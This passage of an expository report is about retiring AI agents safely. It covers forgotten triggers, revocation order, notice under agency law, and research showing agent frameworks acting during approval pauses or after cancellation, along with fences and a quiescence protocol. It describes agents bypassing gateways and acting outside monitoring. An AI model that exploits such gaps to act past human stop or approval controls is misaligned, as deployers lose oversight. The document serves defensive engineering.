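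There seems to be no reliable count of the subscriptions or online accounts that executors miss. The nearest evidence is a 2024 estimate by the Pensions Policy Institute, a UK research body, that pension providers had lost touch with the owners of 3.3 million pension pots, worth £31.1 billion. Most of those owners are presumably alive, so the estimate is only weak evidence about executors, but it suggests that people lose track of accounts even when there is money to collect.

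A paid subscription should be easier to find than an old pension, because regular charges for it appear on bank statements. An executor won't find regular charges for a service that the customer paid for years in advance, such as the agent's blockchain job.

### When suppliers can still rely on an agent

Executors also have to tell people who dealt with the dead person's representatives. Suppose a collector employs a buyer to order antiques. The collector dies, and a dealer who hasn't heard accepts another order from the buyer. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), from an influential summary of US common law, the collector's death ends the buyer's authority only once the buyer has notice of it. The death affects the dealer only once the dealer has notice too. The estate may therefore have to pay for the antiques.

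Agency law separates actual authority, which depends on what the principal has told the agent, from apparent authority, which depends on what a third party reasonably believes because of something the principal said or did. Revocation ends actual authority as soon as the agent has notice of it. Apparent authority lasts until the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent has permission. Several things can end that belief, but a letter is the easiest to prove.

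These rules were written for people and companies. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that an AI agent is not an agent in law, so a court might instead treat the copper workflow's emails as orders from the firm itself. Either way, the firm should write to the supplier to say that the orders are a mistake. The supplier will then find it hard to argue that it relied on them, and the firm would be in a weak position if it knew the supplier was being misled and kept quiet.

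The letter may settle who pays for the copper, but it doesn't stop the workflow from sending orders. The supplier may also keep filling them if the letter goes to the accounts department and software accepts the orders. The firm should ask the supplier to block orders from that address and to confirm that it has.

### Revocation written into contracts

*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a way to give notice as fast as AI agents act. The deployer would enter each agent in an independent registry under the name of a legally responsible person. Organisations that deal with the agent would sign contracts containing clauses that software can check, and each would run a checkpoint, called a legal interlock, that allows or refuses each interaction.

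If the cookware firm revoked its purchasing agent's authority under this system, four things would follow:

1. The agent's credentials would become invalid, along with any it had passed to other agents.
2. The system would send the revocation to each counterparty's interlock, which would then refuse the agent's requests.
3. The registry would record the revocation. The contract could say that this counts as notice to the supplier from that moment.
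4. A log would record when the authority ended and when the agent actually stopped, and the contract would decide who bears any loss in between.

The parties could also agree on a notice period, or on narrowing the agent's permissions where a sudden stop would be expensive.

This would remove much of the argument about whether a supplier knew. But an interlock can't refuse a revoked credential until news of the revocation reaches it or the credential expires, and the experiment by Liu, Yu and Zhang showed that gateways can keep accepting requests when that news doesn't arrive. The registry also wouldn't count as notice to companies outside the contracts unless legislation made it count. The paper presents its claims about preventing failures as design claims that still need a formal specification, and leaves testing for later.

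Existing triggers are a harder problem for the proposal. Invalid credentials wouldn't cancel the limit order the broker has already accepted, so the contract would have to require the broker to cancel open orders on revocation. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which discusses AI agents that act through a user's existing accounts, argues more broadly that revocation should invalidate credentials and also "stop pending automated execution", without closing the user's account. A service could do that for tasks on its own machines if it recorded which agent created them, but it couldn't stop a workflow the same agent had left at another company.

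### Where the comparison breaks down

A deployer is sometimes better placed than an executor. The cookware firm can still sign in to its own payment processor and ask the purchasing manager what the agent was for, and it needs no court's permission to do so. It can also prepare while the agent is running, for example by naming the person who may cancel each account.

The firm has more trouble with accounts in the agent's name, because no court certifies that an AI agent has stopped and that a particular person now acts for it. The price-data company's staff therefore have no standard document to ask for.

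Waiting is also a bigger problem for the firm than for an executor. In the four months after a newspaper notice, the Monday task would run about 17 times, and the copper workflow would place an order whenever stock ran low. A dead person's payments can continue for a while too, but an executor can stop many of them with one call to the bank, whereas the firm has to contact each holder separately.

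An executor's list of old debts also stops growing at the death, because a dead person can't sign anything new. The firm's list may be out of date within days, because the copper workflow can create a new debt every week and a chain like the one that restores the hourly stock check can create new triggers.

There is also no deadline after which a forgotten trigger loses its effect. The probate deadline works because a creditor has to come forward, and a court will reject a claim made too late. A mail server can forward an invoice without anyone making a claim, so the firm can get a similar cutoff only from an expiry date, which most of the agent's items lacked.

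An executor can spend months searching before paying most of the debts, but on the first day the firm should turn off the hosted triggers it already knows about, then search for the others.

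## Recording outside triggers and cancelling them in order

The cookware firm has to search for what its agent left behind because nobody recorded it at the time. An inventory, which lists the triggers, grants, accounts and orders an agent has left with holders, would have made much of that search unnecessary.

### What to record

An entry needs enough detail for a stranger to find the trigger, decide whether anyone still wants it and delete it. For the copper workflow, it might look like this:

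| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Holder | Automation platform, firm's team account |
| Identifier | Workflow 4417 |
| Identity used | Purchasing manager's login, with saved connections to the stock spreadsheet and the manager's mail |
| Condition | Fewer than 200 copper sheets in stock |
| Action | Emails a purchase order to the copper supplier |
| Expiry | None at the platform; review on 30 June |
| How to delete it | Turn off, then delete, from the owner's login |
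| Task it served | Keep copper in stock for the spring range of pans |

The task matters most to whoever reads the entry later. If the entry says the workflow was set up for the spring range, and the firm stopped making that range in May, a new purchasing manager can delete the workflow in June without asking anybody.

The entry should name the credential that deletion requires but not contain it. *HGC* requires that records never reveal reusable credentials, and a thief who copied an inventory full of tokens could get into every account listed. The entry also has to be updated when the trigger changes. A Google notification channel gets a new ID at each renewal, so an entry with the old ID may be useless within a month.

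*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes a similar record for the agent itself, with details including its owner, its permitted tools and whether it may create other agents. An inventory can refer to that record, but it has to cover more than triggers. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) include anything that can preserve, pass on or use an agent's authority, including sessions, queued messages, reservations and pending retries.

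### Writing the entry before the request

A tool gateway is a program that passes an agent's requests to outside services. It can keep the inventory automatically:

1. The agent asks the gateway to create a trigger.
2. The gateway saves an entry marked "planned", with its own reference number.
3. It sends the request to the holder and, where the holder allows, puts the reference number in the trigger's name.
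4. The holder replies with the trigger's identifier.
5. The gateway adds the identifier and marks the entry "confirmed".

A crash can interrupt this at any point:

| When the gateway crashes | Entry in the inventory | At the holder |
|---|---|---|
| Before saving the entry | None | No trigger |
| After saving it, before sending the request | Planned | No trigger |
| After the holder creates the trigger, before the reply arrives | Planned | Active trigger |
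| After the reply arrives, before saving the identifier | Planned | Active trigger |
| After saving the identifier | Confirmed | Active trigger |

A "planned" entry therefore doesn't show whether the trigger exists. Saving the entry only after the reply would be worse, because a crash could then leave an active trigger with no entry.

*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) tested this kind of advance record by interrupting an agent's actions at chosen points, in 7,513 trials on each of two operating systems. In one comparison of 170 trials, the full system left no action without a completed record. Without the advance record and the features that depend on it, all 170 trials left an action without a completed record. Another version kept the advance record but didn't check with the target after a crash. It couldn't determine what had happened in any of the 100 trials where the crash came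 just after the action.

The target in these trials was a small database that Xu controlled, and real services may be harder to check. The full system also handled actions about one-seventh as fast as a system with no safeguards. That slowdown would be a serious problem for an agent that makes thousands of requests an hour, but the firm would hardly notice it if the gateway applied the full procedure only to new triggers.

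To settle a "planned" entry, the gateway can ask the holder for its list and look for the reference number. According to *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), the gateway avoids duplicates if it checks first and repeats the request only when nothing is there, provided the first result is visible by then. If the holder's list is slow to update, the gateway may miss the first copper workflow and create a second. *From Evidence to Effect* (2026) therefore keeps the entry open while the outcome is unknown and allows a retry only after confirming that the first request had no effect.

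An idempotency key, a unique label that lets a service recognise a repeated request, is more dependable. *Nexus* (2026), which describes a system for running agents across different machines, reports tests in which an agent's process died after an outside service completed a step but before the agent recorded it. In six runs, the system paused on the unknown result until somebody told it to retry, and the retries produced six duplicates. In six other runs, the service recognised repeated keys and no duplicates occurred.

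The gateway should create the key, because an agent may phrase its request differently the second time. Ding and colleagues describe this problem in agents restored from a saved state. The service treats their slightly changed requests as new.

### What the inventory misses

The gateway records only the requests that pass through it. If the agent adds a forwarding rule by clicking through the manager's mail settings, the gateway may record a series of clicks but no request to create a rule. One remedy is to list the mailbox's rules before and after each browser session and record any difference. An agent that holds its own credentials can also bypass the gateway, so the gateway should hold them instead.

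Personal accounts are another gap. If the manager asks the agent to schedule a task in a personal Gemini account, the request may not pass through the firm's gateway.

A trigger can also create other triggers without the agent. The gateway might record the Apps Script project that checks the stock, but not the hourly trigger that the project's code reinstalls each morning. If each record also noted whether a trigger can create others, the firm would know where to look for unrecorded ones. The Australian Signals Directorate's joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), warns more generally that an agent's tools may operate outside the system's monitoring boundary.

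### Listing triggers and listening for messages

The firm can look for unrecorded triggers by querying each holder for the triggers it stores. It can also keep the agent's old callback addresses open with a listener, a small program that logs whatever arrives and does nothing else.

| | Asking holders for lists | Keeping callback addresses open |
|---|---|---|
| Can find | Callback and hosted triggers | Callback triggers, even at holders nobody remembers |
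| Can miss | Holders nobody thought to ask; accounts the firm can't open; services with no list | Hosted triggers; callbacks with nothing to report; callbacks sent to other addresses |
| Time needed | Minutes or hours for each holder | Until the rarest event occurs, perhaps a year |
| Main drawback | Needs working credentials | A careless reply can keep a registration active |

A listener can't reveal a hosted trigger because the holder has no reason to contact the firm's server. The mail provider could forward a thousand invoices to the bookkeeper without the listener receiving any messages. An empty log is therefore no evidence about six of the agent's eight items.

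Unlike a server that is back in normal use, a listener at an abandoned address can log the message and return an error. One message is usually enough to identify the holder, and repeated errors lead some holders to disable the registration. The listener should not answer Microsoft Graph's validation requests, because returning the token would let a program create a new subscription to that address.

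The two methods work best together. If an unexpected message arrives from a shipping company, the firm can ask that company for its full list, which may include a hosted trigger that the listener would never have detected.

### Revoking first or deleting first

Revoking the agent's credentials is fast and stops the agent from using them to create more triggers. If the cookware firm revoked everything at once, including the grants in the manager's name, the copper workflow and the Monday task would lose access to the manager's mail, and the mail subscription would soon stop sending notices. The other five items would continue because they no longer need the agent's credentials.

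Revoking the agent's access first would also make three items harder to remove. Only the agent's application can delete the mail subscription, only its private key can cancel the blockchain job, and only its login opens the price-data account.

Deleting first avoids this problem but leaves the agent's authority active in the meantime. The workflow can order more copper while somebody is still reading its settings, and a chain of triggers can replace whatever the firm deletes. A better sequence has six steps:

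1. Stop new registrations. The firm stops the agent's process but keeps its disk, and sets the gateway to refuse any request that creates or renews something. Requests to list and delete still go through.
2. Pause hosted work, starting with anything that can restore other triggers.
3. Export each holder's list, with settings and run histories.
4. Delete the triggers and close the accounts.
5. Revoke the credentials.
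6. Watch the holders' histories and the listener's log for new activity.

The firm pauses workflows early because a pause is reversible, so it can do this before it fully understands what a workflow is for. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) also recommends isolating a suspect item and recording its origin before deleting it, because deletion can destroy evidence of what happened. Zhu and Wang's protocol similarly starts by preventing the withdrawn authority from creating or expanding permissions, then closes whatever is already outstanding.

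Commercial advice differs on the order. A checklist from UC Today, a trade publication, deals with credentials before workflows, which risks the lockout described above. Kovrr, a software vendor, advises freezing new work, letting current work finish, redirecting incoming traffic and then revoking access. Letting work finish suits a support agent halfway through answering a customer, but a purchasing agent might go on to complete a large purchase.

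### When to revoke first

Revoking the credentials first makes sense if someone else has them, as in the Drift theft, or if the agent is doing damage faster than anyone can delete its triggers. The firm has to weigh the likely loss during an orderly cleanup against the loss from triggers it could no longer cancel.

At the cookware firm, those items could cost about $25,000 over a year, from twelve blockchain payments of $2,000 and twelve data charges of $90. The average reported loss from business email compromise is about $123,000. If a thief had the manager's mail token, revoking first would be worthwhile as long as waiting to revoke added more than about a one-in-five chance of such a fraud.

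The firm rarely has to make this choice for every credential at once. It can revoke the stolen mail token immediately and keep the private key and the data company's login if the thief doesn't have them. If the thief has the secret that the agent's application uses to sign in, the firm can replace the secret and keep the application, which it needs to remove the mail subscription.

*Authorization Architectures* gives an agent's identity four states (registered, active, suspended and retired), so that revoking access doesn't require deleting the record. Suspension is the right response to an emergency, but retirement must still follow, because a revoked identity may keep its registration and its trusted links to other services (*Identity Management for Agentic AI*, 2025).

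### Cancelling the eight items

Suppose the firm starts at 2 p.m. on a Friday with one person who has all the necessary logins. The times below are estimates for this invented case.

| Item | Pause or stop | Delete and check | What the firm can't cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation workflow | 5 min | 10 min | Orders the supplier has accepted |
| Open limit order | 10 min | Done when stopped | Contracts already bought |
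| Blockchain job | 15 min | 15 min | Payments already released |
| Scheduled assistant task | 5 min | 5 min | Emails already sent |
| Forwarding rule | 5 min | 10 min | Copies the bookkeeper already has |
| Payment webhook | Not needed | 5 min | Nothing |
| Mail-change subscription | Not needed | 5 min | Possibly retries already under way |
| Paid account | Not possible | 20 min | Payments owed under the contract |

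Stopping new registrations takes five minutes, and pausing or stopping the five hosted items takes another 40. By 2:45 p.m. the paid account is the only hosted item still active. Exporting the lists takes 25 minutes, deleting takes 70 and revoking takes 15, so the firm finishes at 4:35 p.m. and starts watching.

The ten minutes for the limit order include time to check whether the order protects another purchase. The blockchain job takes longer because the registry may allow payments for about ten minutes after a cancellation. The firm then withdraws the remaining money, if the contract allows this. These steps require the private key, so nobody should wipe the agent's disk before the job is gone.

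Deleting the trigger does not reverse anything in the last column. *HGC* says that nobody should present a cancellation as having undone an outside effect without evidence that a separate action reversed it. For the copper, the evidence would be the supplier's agreement to take the sheets back.

### Work that other people rely on

Stopping a forgotten trigger can do more harm than leaving it alone. If the bookkeeper prepares the firm's tax return from the forwarded invoices, deleting the forwarding rule without notice could make the return wrong. Cancelling the payment scheduled for the first of the month could leave the overseas supplier unpaid for a crate of pan handles it has already shipped.

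The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 40*, part of the Australian government's technical standard for AI, requires agencies to analyse the effects of retiring a system and to tell employees, partners and users beforehand. Guy Bourgault of the technology services company Concentrix, quoted in IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, suggests reviewing the agent's last 60 days of activity, mapping what depends on the agent, and deactivating it before removing it. A 60-day review would cover the Monday task and the monthly payment but could miss anything that runs quarterly or yearly.

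The firm should compare the harm of pausing an automation by mistake with the harm of leaving it on too long. An unwanted copper order could cost thousands of dollars, while a wanted one can usually wait until Monday, so pausing the workflow is the safer mistake. The firm can phone before turning off the forwarding rule, because another week of forwarded invoices does little harm if the bookkeeper still works there.

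Work that somebody still needs should get a new owner and fresh permission. Zhu and Wang allow shared work to continue only if it has sufficient, current authorisation that doesn't depend on the withdrawn one. Changing a label doesn't count. At the cookware firm, an accounts clerk could create a new forwarding rule with a review date, test it and then delete the agent's rule.

### Choices that make cancelling easier

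**Default expiry.** The gateway can refuse to create a trigger without an end date. If the holder doesn't support end dates, the gateway can delete the trigger on the review date, but only if the gateway is still running then. Expiry will sometimes stop useful work, so somebody should get a reminder a week or two earlier.

In joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and five cyber security agencies from Australia's allies advise that agents shouldn't delegate authority without approval unless there are expiry timers and a record of who granted what. They also recommend replacing long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when a job is finished. This protects the accounts, but a credential that expires before the cleanup can lock the firm out, just as revocation does.

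The same guidance calls for each agent to have its own cryptographic identity, and for organisations to regularly compare their register of agents with the agents that are running. Kovrr suggests asking whether disabling the agent would lock out a person. At the cookware firm it would, because the workflow and the Monday task both use the manager's accounts.

A monthly spending cap limits how fast a forgotten trigger can spend money, but it doesn't limit the total unless the trigger also expires. The bank, card issuer or holder should control the cap so that the agent can't raise it.

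The firm can give a person or a cleanup program a separate login that can list and delete the agent's triggers but can't create them or spend money. The firm could then revoke the agent's access immediately and still delete its triggers afterwards. If a service combines creating and deleting in one permission, the firm may have to use an administrator's login.

Shanti Greene of the software company AnswerRocket described to IT Brew a related approach that uses the credential manager Infisical to give agents access on demand without showing them the credentials. This way, deleting an agent doesn't delete the firm's only copy of a login.

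### What decommissioning guidance asks for

Official guidance on retiring AI systems mostly concerns equipment and data under the deployer's control. In *Statement 41* of its July 2025 standard, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2025) tells agencies to keep compliance records, disable and wipe dedicated computing resources, and terminate the associated cloud services. A later addendum for AI agents, *Decommission*, adds shutting down each agent's processes, decommissioning its data and memory, and removing or repurposing its tools, logs and other resources.

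An agency could read "resources" to include a webhook or a mail rule, but neither page mentions triggers at outside services. Agencies also need to reconcile the addendum's advice on removing logs with the duty to keep records, since an agent's logs may be the only evidence of what it registered. The guidance from the six cyber security agencies covers designing, developing, deploying and operating agents, but has no separate stage for retiring them.

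UC Today's checklist includes disabling scheduled jobs and webhooks, and Pillar Security's *Untracked Agent Decommissioning* describes a retired pilot agent whose nightly task keeps running for months. Because these sources are a trade publication and a security vendor, they suggest useful checks but give little evidence of how common the problem is.

Researchers have started to address the gap. Frimpong's *AI Debris* (2026) argues that governance frameworks treat withdrawing an AI system as a technical shutdown, and proposes a checklist that auditors could use after a withdrawal. The paper is mainly about institutional effects such as lost skills and unresolved responsibility. UNIDIR's *Decommissioning military AI systems* (2026) describes current practice as opaque and announces a two-year project, focused on military systems, to contribute to international standards.

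There is also little research on undoing what agents have done. Of the 435 works in Ding and colleagues' survey, 27 offered any rollback mechanism, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. The 27 include systems that only reverse a change to the agent's own memory or compensate for a half-finished workflow. Even fewer reverse an outside effect, such as a payment. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) similarly examined 63 public documents about agents, including some research papers, and found recovery or rollback clearly present in two and partly present in 38. Many of those 38 mentioned it without specifying which effects could be undone.

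## Proving that nothing can restart the work

When the cookware firm finishes its cleanup on Friday afternoon, it has confirmation that the agent's process has ended, the holders have accepted the cancellations, and the mail provider has revoked the token. All three confirmations can be accurate while some of the agent's work still goes ahead.

### A reservation that completes after the shutdown

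Zhu and Wang give a counterexample. An agent makes a reservation with an outside service, then puts a message in a durable queue, which keeps messages until another program collects them. The message tells a remote worker program to complete the reservation. The deployer then gets a successful reply to its cancellation request, revokes the agent's token and sees the process exit. The worker still collects the message and completes the reservation, so if it was for 200 copper sheets, the firm buys them despite the shutdown.

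When an agent's process exits, that shows only that one program has stopped. Revoking the agent's token doesn't stop a message that a queue has already accepted if the worker processing it doesn't need the token. An accepted cancellation request often means only that the service will try to cancel the work.

Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* describes an extension to a widely used standard for connecting AI models to tools. The extension lets a tool answer a request with a reference to a long-running task instead of a result. A program can ask to cancel the task, but a Model Context Protocol guide warns that the task may still end in a way other than cancellation after the tool acknowledges the request. Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for cancelling an agent's task, tells developers to expect no more updates if the agent supports cancellation, but the task could still have effects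 after the updates stop.

### Actions after a stop in six agent frameworks

In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested what happens when someone tries to stop an agent built with one of six open-source frameworks. Most of the tests used no language model. Khan wrote small workflows whose tools added a line to a log when they would have acted, then compared the log with the time of the stop.

| Framework | Acted while a parallel step waited for approval | Acted after cancellation | Acted after a timeout |
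|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes, on worker threads | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | Yes, on worker threads | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | Yes, on worker threads | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | Yes, on worker threads | No |
| CrewAI | Has no approval step before an action | Yes | The timeout error appeared only after the action |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A framework can stop waiting for a worker thread, a part of the program that runs alongside the rest, and report the run as cancelled while the thread carries on and sends the email. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no built-in timeout for a whole run, so Khan set one in the surrounding program. The OpenAI kit did better because it rejected timeouts on tools it couldn't interrupt.

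The approval failure also occurred with real models. Khan gave four models three tasks chosen to provoke it and ran each task 100 times per model. LangGraph paused one branch for a person's approval while the consequential action, such as a transfer, was on a parallel branch. In 215 of the 1,200 runs, the action went ahead during the pause, so a rejection would have come too late. This happened in 133 runs with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek's model.

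The failure occurs only when a model requests a consequential action and a harmless lookup in the same turn, and it happened every time a model did so. The 18 per cent is therefore not an everyday failure rate. On a customer service benchmark that Khan didn't write, none of the 71 relevant batches of requests combined the two. The models are fairly old, and newer ones may request such combinations more or less often. But a better model wouldn't remove the fault, because it is in how the framework schedules the work.

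Khan then built SoundGate, a separate program that checks every action before a tool takes it. SoundGate holds actions that need approval, blocks repeats of actions it has already released, and blocks everything from a cancelled run, however late the request arrives. With SoundGate in place, none of the 1,200 live runs acted during the pause, and the program blocked the failures found in all six frameworks. It added about a millisecond to each action in a benchmark test and blocked none of the 20 legitimate actions.

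SoundGate is an example of a fence, a check at the point of action that refuses any request made under withdrawn authority. It works only if every action passes through it, so a tool that a developer forgets to connect acts as before. Khan reduces this risk by having the operating system block the tools' network access to everything except the gate, so a forgotten tool fails with an error instead of acting unnoticed.

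The gate can't recall an action it has already released. It also can't stop a hosted trigger, because the mail provider forwards invoices without checking the firm's gate. Khan didn't test hosted commercial agent platforms, whose internal workings outsiders can't examine in the same way. When work runs on another company's machines, that company has to provide the fence.

### The last chance to prevent an effect

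A service can check permission too early. Suppose a mail server checks a program's permission at 5:00:00 p.m. and sends its message at 5:00:02. If the firm withdraws the permission at 5:00:01, the server will refuse the program's next request but may still send this message. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Does Authorization End?*, calls the last point at which an effect can be prevented its "effect frontier". In this example, it comes just before the server sends the message, about two seconds after the permission check.

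Withdrawing authority therefore requires the service to stop accepting new work under the old permission, which Santos-Grueiro calls future-use closure. The service also has to make sure that work it has already authorised can't cause an effect the deployer would reject, which is effect closure. Work may continue as long as it can only have effects the deployer still accepts. For example, a supplier's server could go on preparing a delivery that the cookware firm wants.

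Santos-Grueiro tested this distinction on NATS, software that passes messages between programs. The experiment paused a program while it was processing a message it had collected from NATS. An operator's command then deleted the stored messages, and NATS reported none stored and none pending. In all 30 trials, the program still published its result when it resumed. NATS's counts were correct, but they covered only its own storage, not the program that had already taken the message.

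The fix was to track which programs had collected messages and wait for them to finish before reporting the deletion complete. In 30 trials, no results appeared after that report, and all 30 pieces of wanted work finished. A deployer who empties an agent's queue should likewise check whether any program had already collected messages from it.

Kafka stores streams of records on several servers, called brokers. When Santos-Grueiro deleted a program's permission to write, Kafka reported success while one broker was still using the old permission, and that broker accepted a forbidden record in all ten trials. Waiting until every broker had applied the deletion was not enough, because a request that a broker had already approved, and that Santos-Grueiro had paused, still wrote its record once released. An early model of the system missed this because it ended at the permission check, before the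 write.

The repair, Effect Fence, marks each approved request until the broker has written its record. To withdraw a permission, it blocks new requests, confirms that every broker has applied the change, and waits until no marked requests remain. In ten trials, it allowed no forbidden writes and let all ten authorised writes finish. The wait was typically under 20 milliseconds once the brokers' reports were up to date. But in a small test system, the full version reduced the volume of writes by 15 to 19 per cent, a large reduction for a busy service.

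Both experiments deliberately paused work at the worst moment, so they show what can happen but not how often. The Kafka repair covers only one kind of write on a fixed set of servers.

### Four steps to a joint answer

Even if every service has closed its own gaps, a deployer needs to know whether the services together have left anything out. Zhu and Wang propose a protocol for this. Its goal is quiescence, the state in which withdrawn authority can cause no further effect. The main steps are:

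1. **Retire the authority.** The deployer makes a permanent record that the agent's original permission has ended, and nobody can use it to issue further permissions. The record also fixes the list of services to check and of messages already sent between them.
2. **Fence each service.** Every service on the list starts refusing actions under the retired permission. If it accepted an action before its fence was in place, it has to issue a receipt for that action.
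3. **Account for messages in transit.** Each message between services has its own ID. The receiving service must show that it accepted the message, refused it or let it expire. If it accepted the message, it must also account for the resulting work.
4. **Combine signed reports.** Each service signs a report on its own part. A separate program checks that the reports concern the same shutdown, cover the whole list and agree with one another.

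The third step is necessary because two accurate reports can both miss a message in transit. Suppose the automation platform sends a copper order at 3:00:00, then reports that it has no work left. At 3:00:01, the supplier's system reports that it has no orders from the agent. The order arrives at 3:00:02 and goes through.

The check requires the set of message IDs sent to match the set of IDs whose outcome is known. Comparing totals isn't enough. If the platform sent messages 17, 18 and 19, and the supplier logged 17 twice and 19 once, both totals would be three even though 18 was still on its way.

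The checking program gives one of three verdicts:

- **Quiescent:** every service has reported, every fence is in place, and all earlier work and messages are accounted for.
- **Not quiescent:** the evidence identifies something that can still act, or an action that got past a fence.
- **Indeterminate:** evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory, but nobody has identified anything still active.

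If one service reports a live trigger and another doesn't reply, the verdict is "not quiescent", because the known trigger can still restart the work, whatever the other service's state. A missing reply never counts as proof that a service has no live triggers. A deadline counts as proof only if the service enforces it, as with a subscription that reliably expires.

A "quiescent" verdict is reliable only if the list of services is complete, every relevant action passes through a fence, and the services' records survive a crash. The reports must also be true, since a signature proves only who made them. Even a correct verdict doesn't mean that earlier purchases have been reversed or that every program has stopped.

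The complete list is probably the hardest of these for the cookware firm. The protocol can only check what is on the list. If nobody recorded the script that recreates the hourly stock check, no service will report on it, and the firm could get a positive verdict while the script is still running.

Zhu and Wang tested an implementation on 17 cases, using simulated services on one computer. In the most useful comparison, a worker had already scheduled an action before the shutdown began:

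| What the controller did | Result of the scheduled action |
|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | Accepted in both cases |
| Cancelled it and retired the authority | Accepted in the one case |
| Cancelled it, retired the authority and fenced the service | Refused in both cases |

The fence also held after a restart and against a process working from old information. Two cases with missing evidence correctly came out as indeterminate. All 17 results matched expectations, and a separately written checker rejected all 44 records that the researchers had altered to hide errors. This is good evidence that the implementation follows its own rules, but the tests used no real mail provider, broker or automation platform.

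### Services that can't support a positive verdict

Some services offer no complete list of pending work, no fence, no enforced expiry and no final receipt. Zhu and Wang prove that no checking method can reliably confirm that such a service has no work left. Their argument compares a service that has nothing left to do with one that holds a single delayed job that will act next month, and shows that the deployer sees the same evidence in both cases.

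Suppose a checker answers "quiescent" with probability p in the harmless situation. It has the same evidence in the other situation, so it also answers "quiescent" with probability p there, where that answer is wrong. It can rule out this mistake only if p is zero, which means never clearing the service even when it is harmless. Making the checker more intelligent doesn't solve this, and waiting solves it only if the deployer knows the longest possible delay.

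The firm can apply the three verdicts informally to its own leftovers, although its holders don't issue the signed reports that the protocol requires. Suppose it has this evidence on Friday evening:

| Item | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Limit order | The broker gives a final status of "cancelled", with nothing filled, and refuses new orders from the agent's login | Quiescent |
| Blockchain job | The registry shows the job as cancelled, but the payment contract still holds $24,000 and anyone can call it | Not quiescent |
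| Monday assistant task | The task has gone from the list, but the company doesn't show whether a run is under way or waiting | Indeterminate |

The limit order would still get a positive verdict if the broker had bought three copper contracts before the cancellation, as long as the final status listed them. The firm would own the copper, but the order could not buy any more.

The conclusion about the blockchain contract would change if the firm could withdraw the money from it. Anyone could then check the public record to confirm that the contract was empty, without having to trust a company's statement.

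The Monday task emails suppliers through the manager's mail account, so the firm can make up for some of the missing evidence by revoking the assistant's grant at the mail provider and waiting for any remaining access token to expire. If the task can act only through mail, a hidden run can then do little harm. The formal verdict would still be indeterminate, because the assistant company hasn't accounted for its part, but the firm could reasonably stop worrying about the task.

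A clerk's copy of the task could keep running after a correct "quiescent" verdict on the manager's permission, because nobody has withdrawn the clerk's permission. The firm has to decide whether to end the agent's authority or the work itself. To end the work, it has to search other people's accounts too.

### What services gain from giving proof

Brokers already tell customers whether an order has filled, because neither side could settle its accounts otherwise. The defence company Anduril also needs a definite answer when its software cancels a task it has already sent to an agent. Its *CancelTask* requires the agent to either mark the task as cancelled or reject the request and explain why. This is more useful than a bare acknowledgement, but it covers only one task.

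Elsewhere the incentive is weaker. A fence takes engineering work and can slow a service for every customer, but it mainly benefits the few who are shutting something down. A company that signs a statement that nothing can still act could also face a legal claim if the statement is wrong. When Santos-Grueiro reported the NATS result privately, the maintainers replied that the behaviour was intended. That is fair, since NATS never promised to stop programs that had already collected their messages, but it means the deployer has to track those programs.

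Some services have a suitable control that agents can't use. GitHub's API can refuse to merge a code change if someone has altered it since the review. The agent tool that Santos-Grueiro tested left out that option, and in a trial it merged the altered version. In a wider check of 20 operations, the agents' tools preserved the relevant control in 11 and dropped, weakened or moved it in the other nine. This is probably the easiest problem to fix, because adding an existing option to a tool should take much less work than building a new control.

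Incomplete documentation is another obstacle. Santos-Grueiro tried to analyse eight operations, but for seven there was too little evidence about what happened after authorisation to reach any verdict. The eight were a test of the method, not a representative sample, but a deployer relying on public help pages is likely to have the same difficulty.

Large customers could change these incentives by asking for the evidence before they sign a contract. A small cookware firm has less influence, but it can choose between services. It could create a harmless task during a free trial, delete it while it is running, and see whether the service reports what happened to that run.
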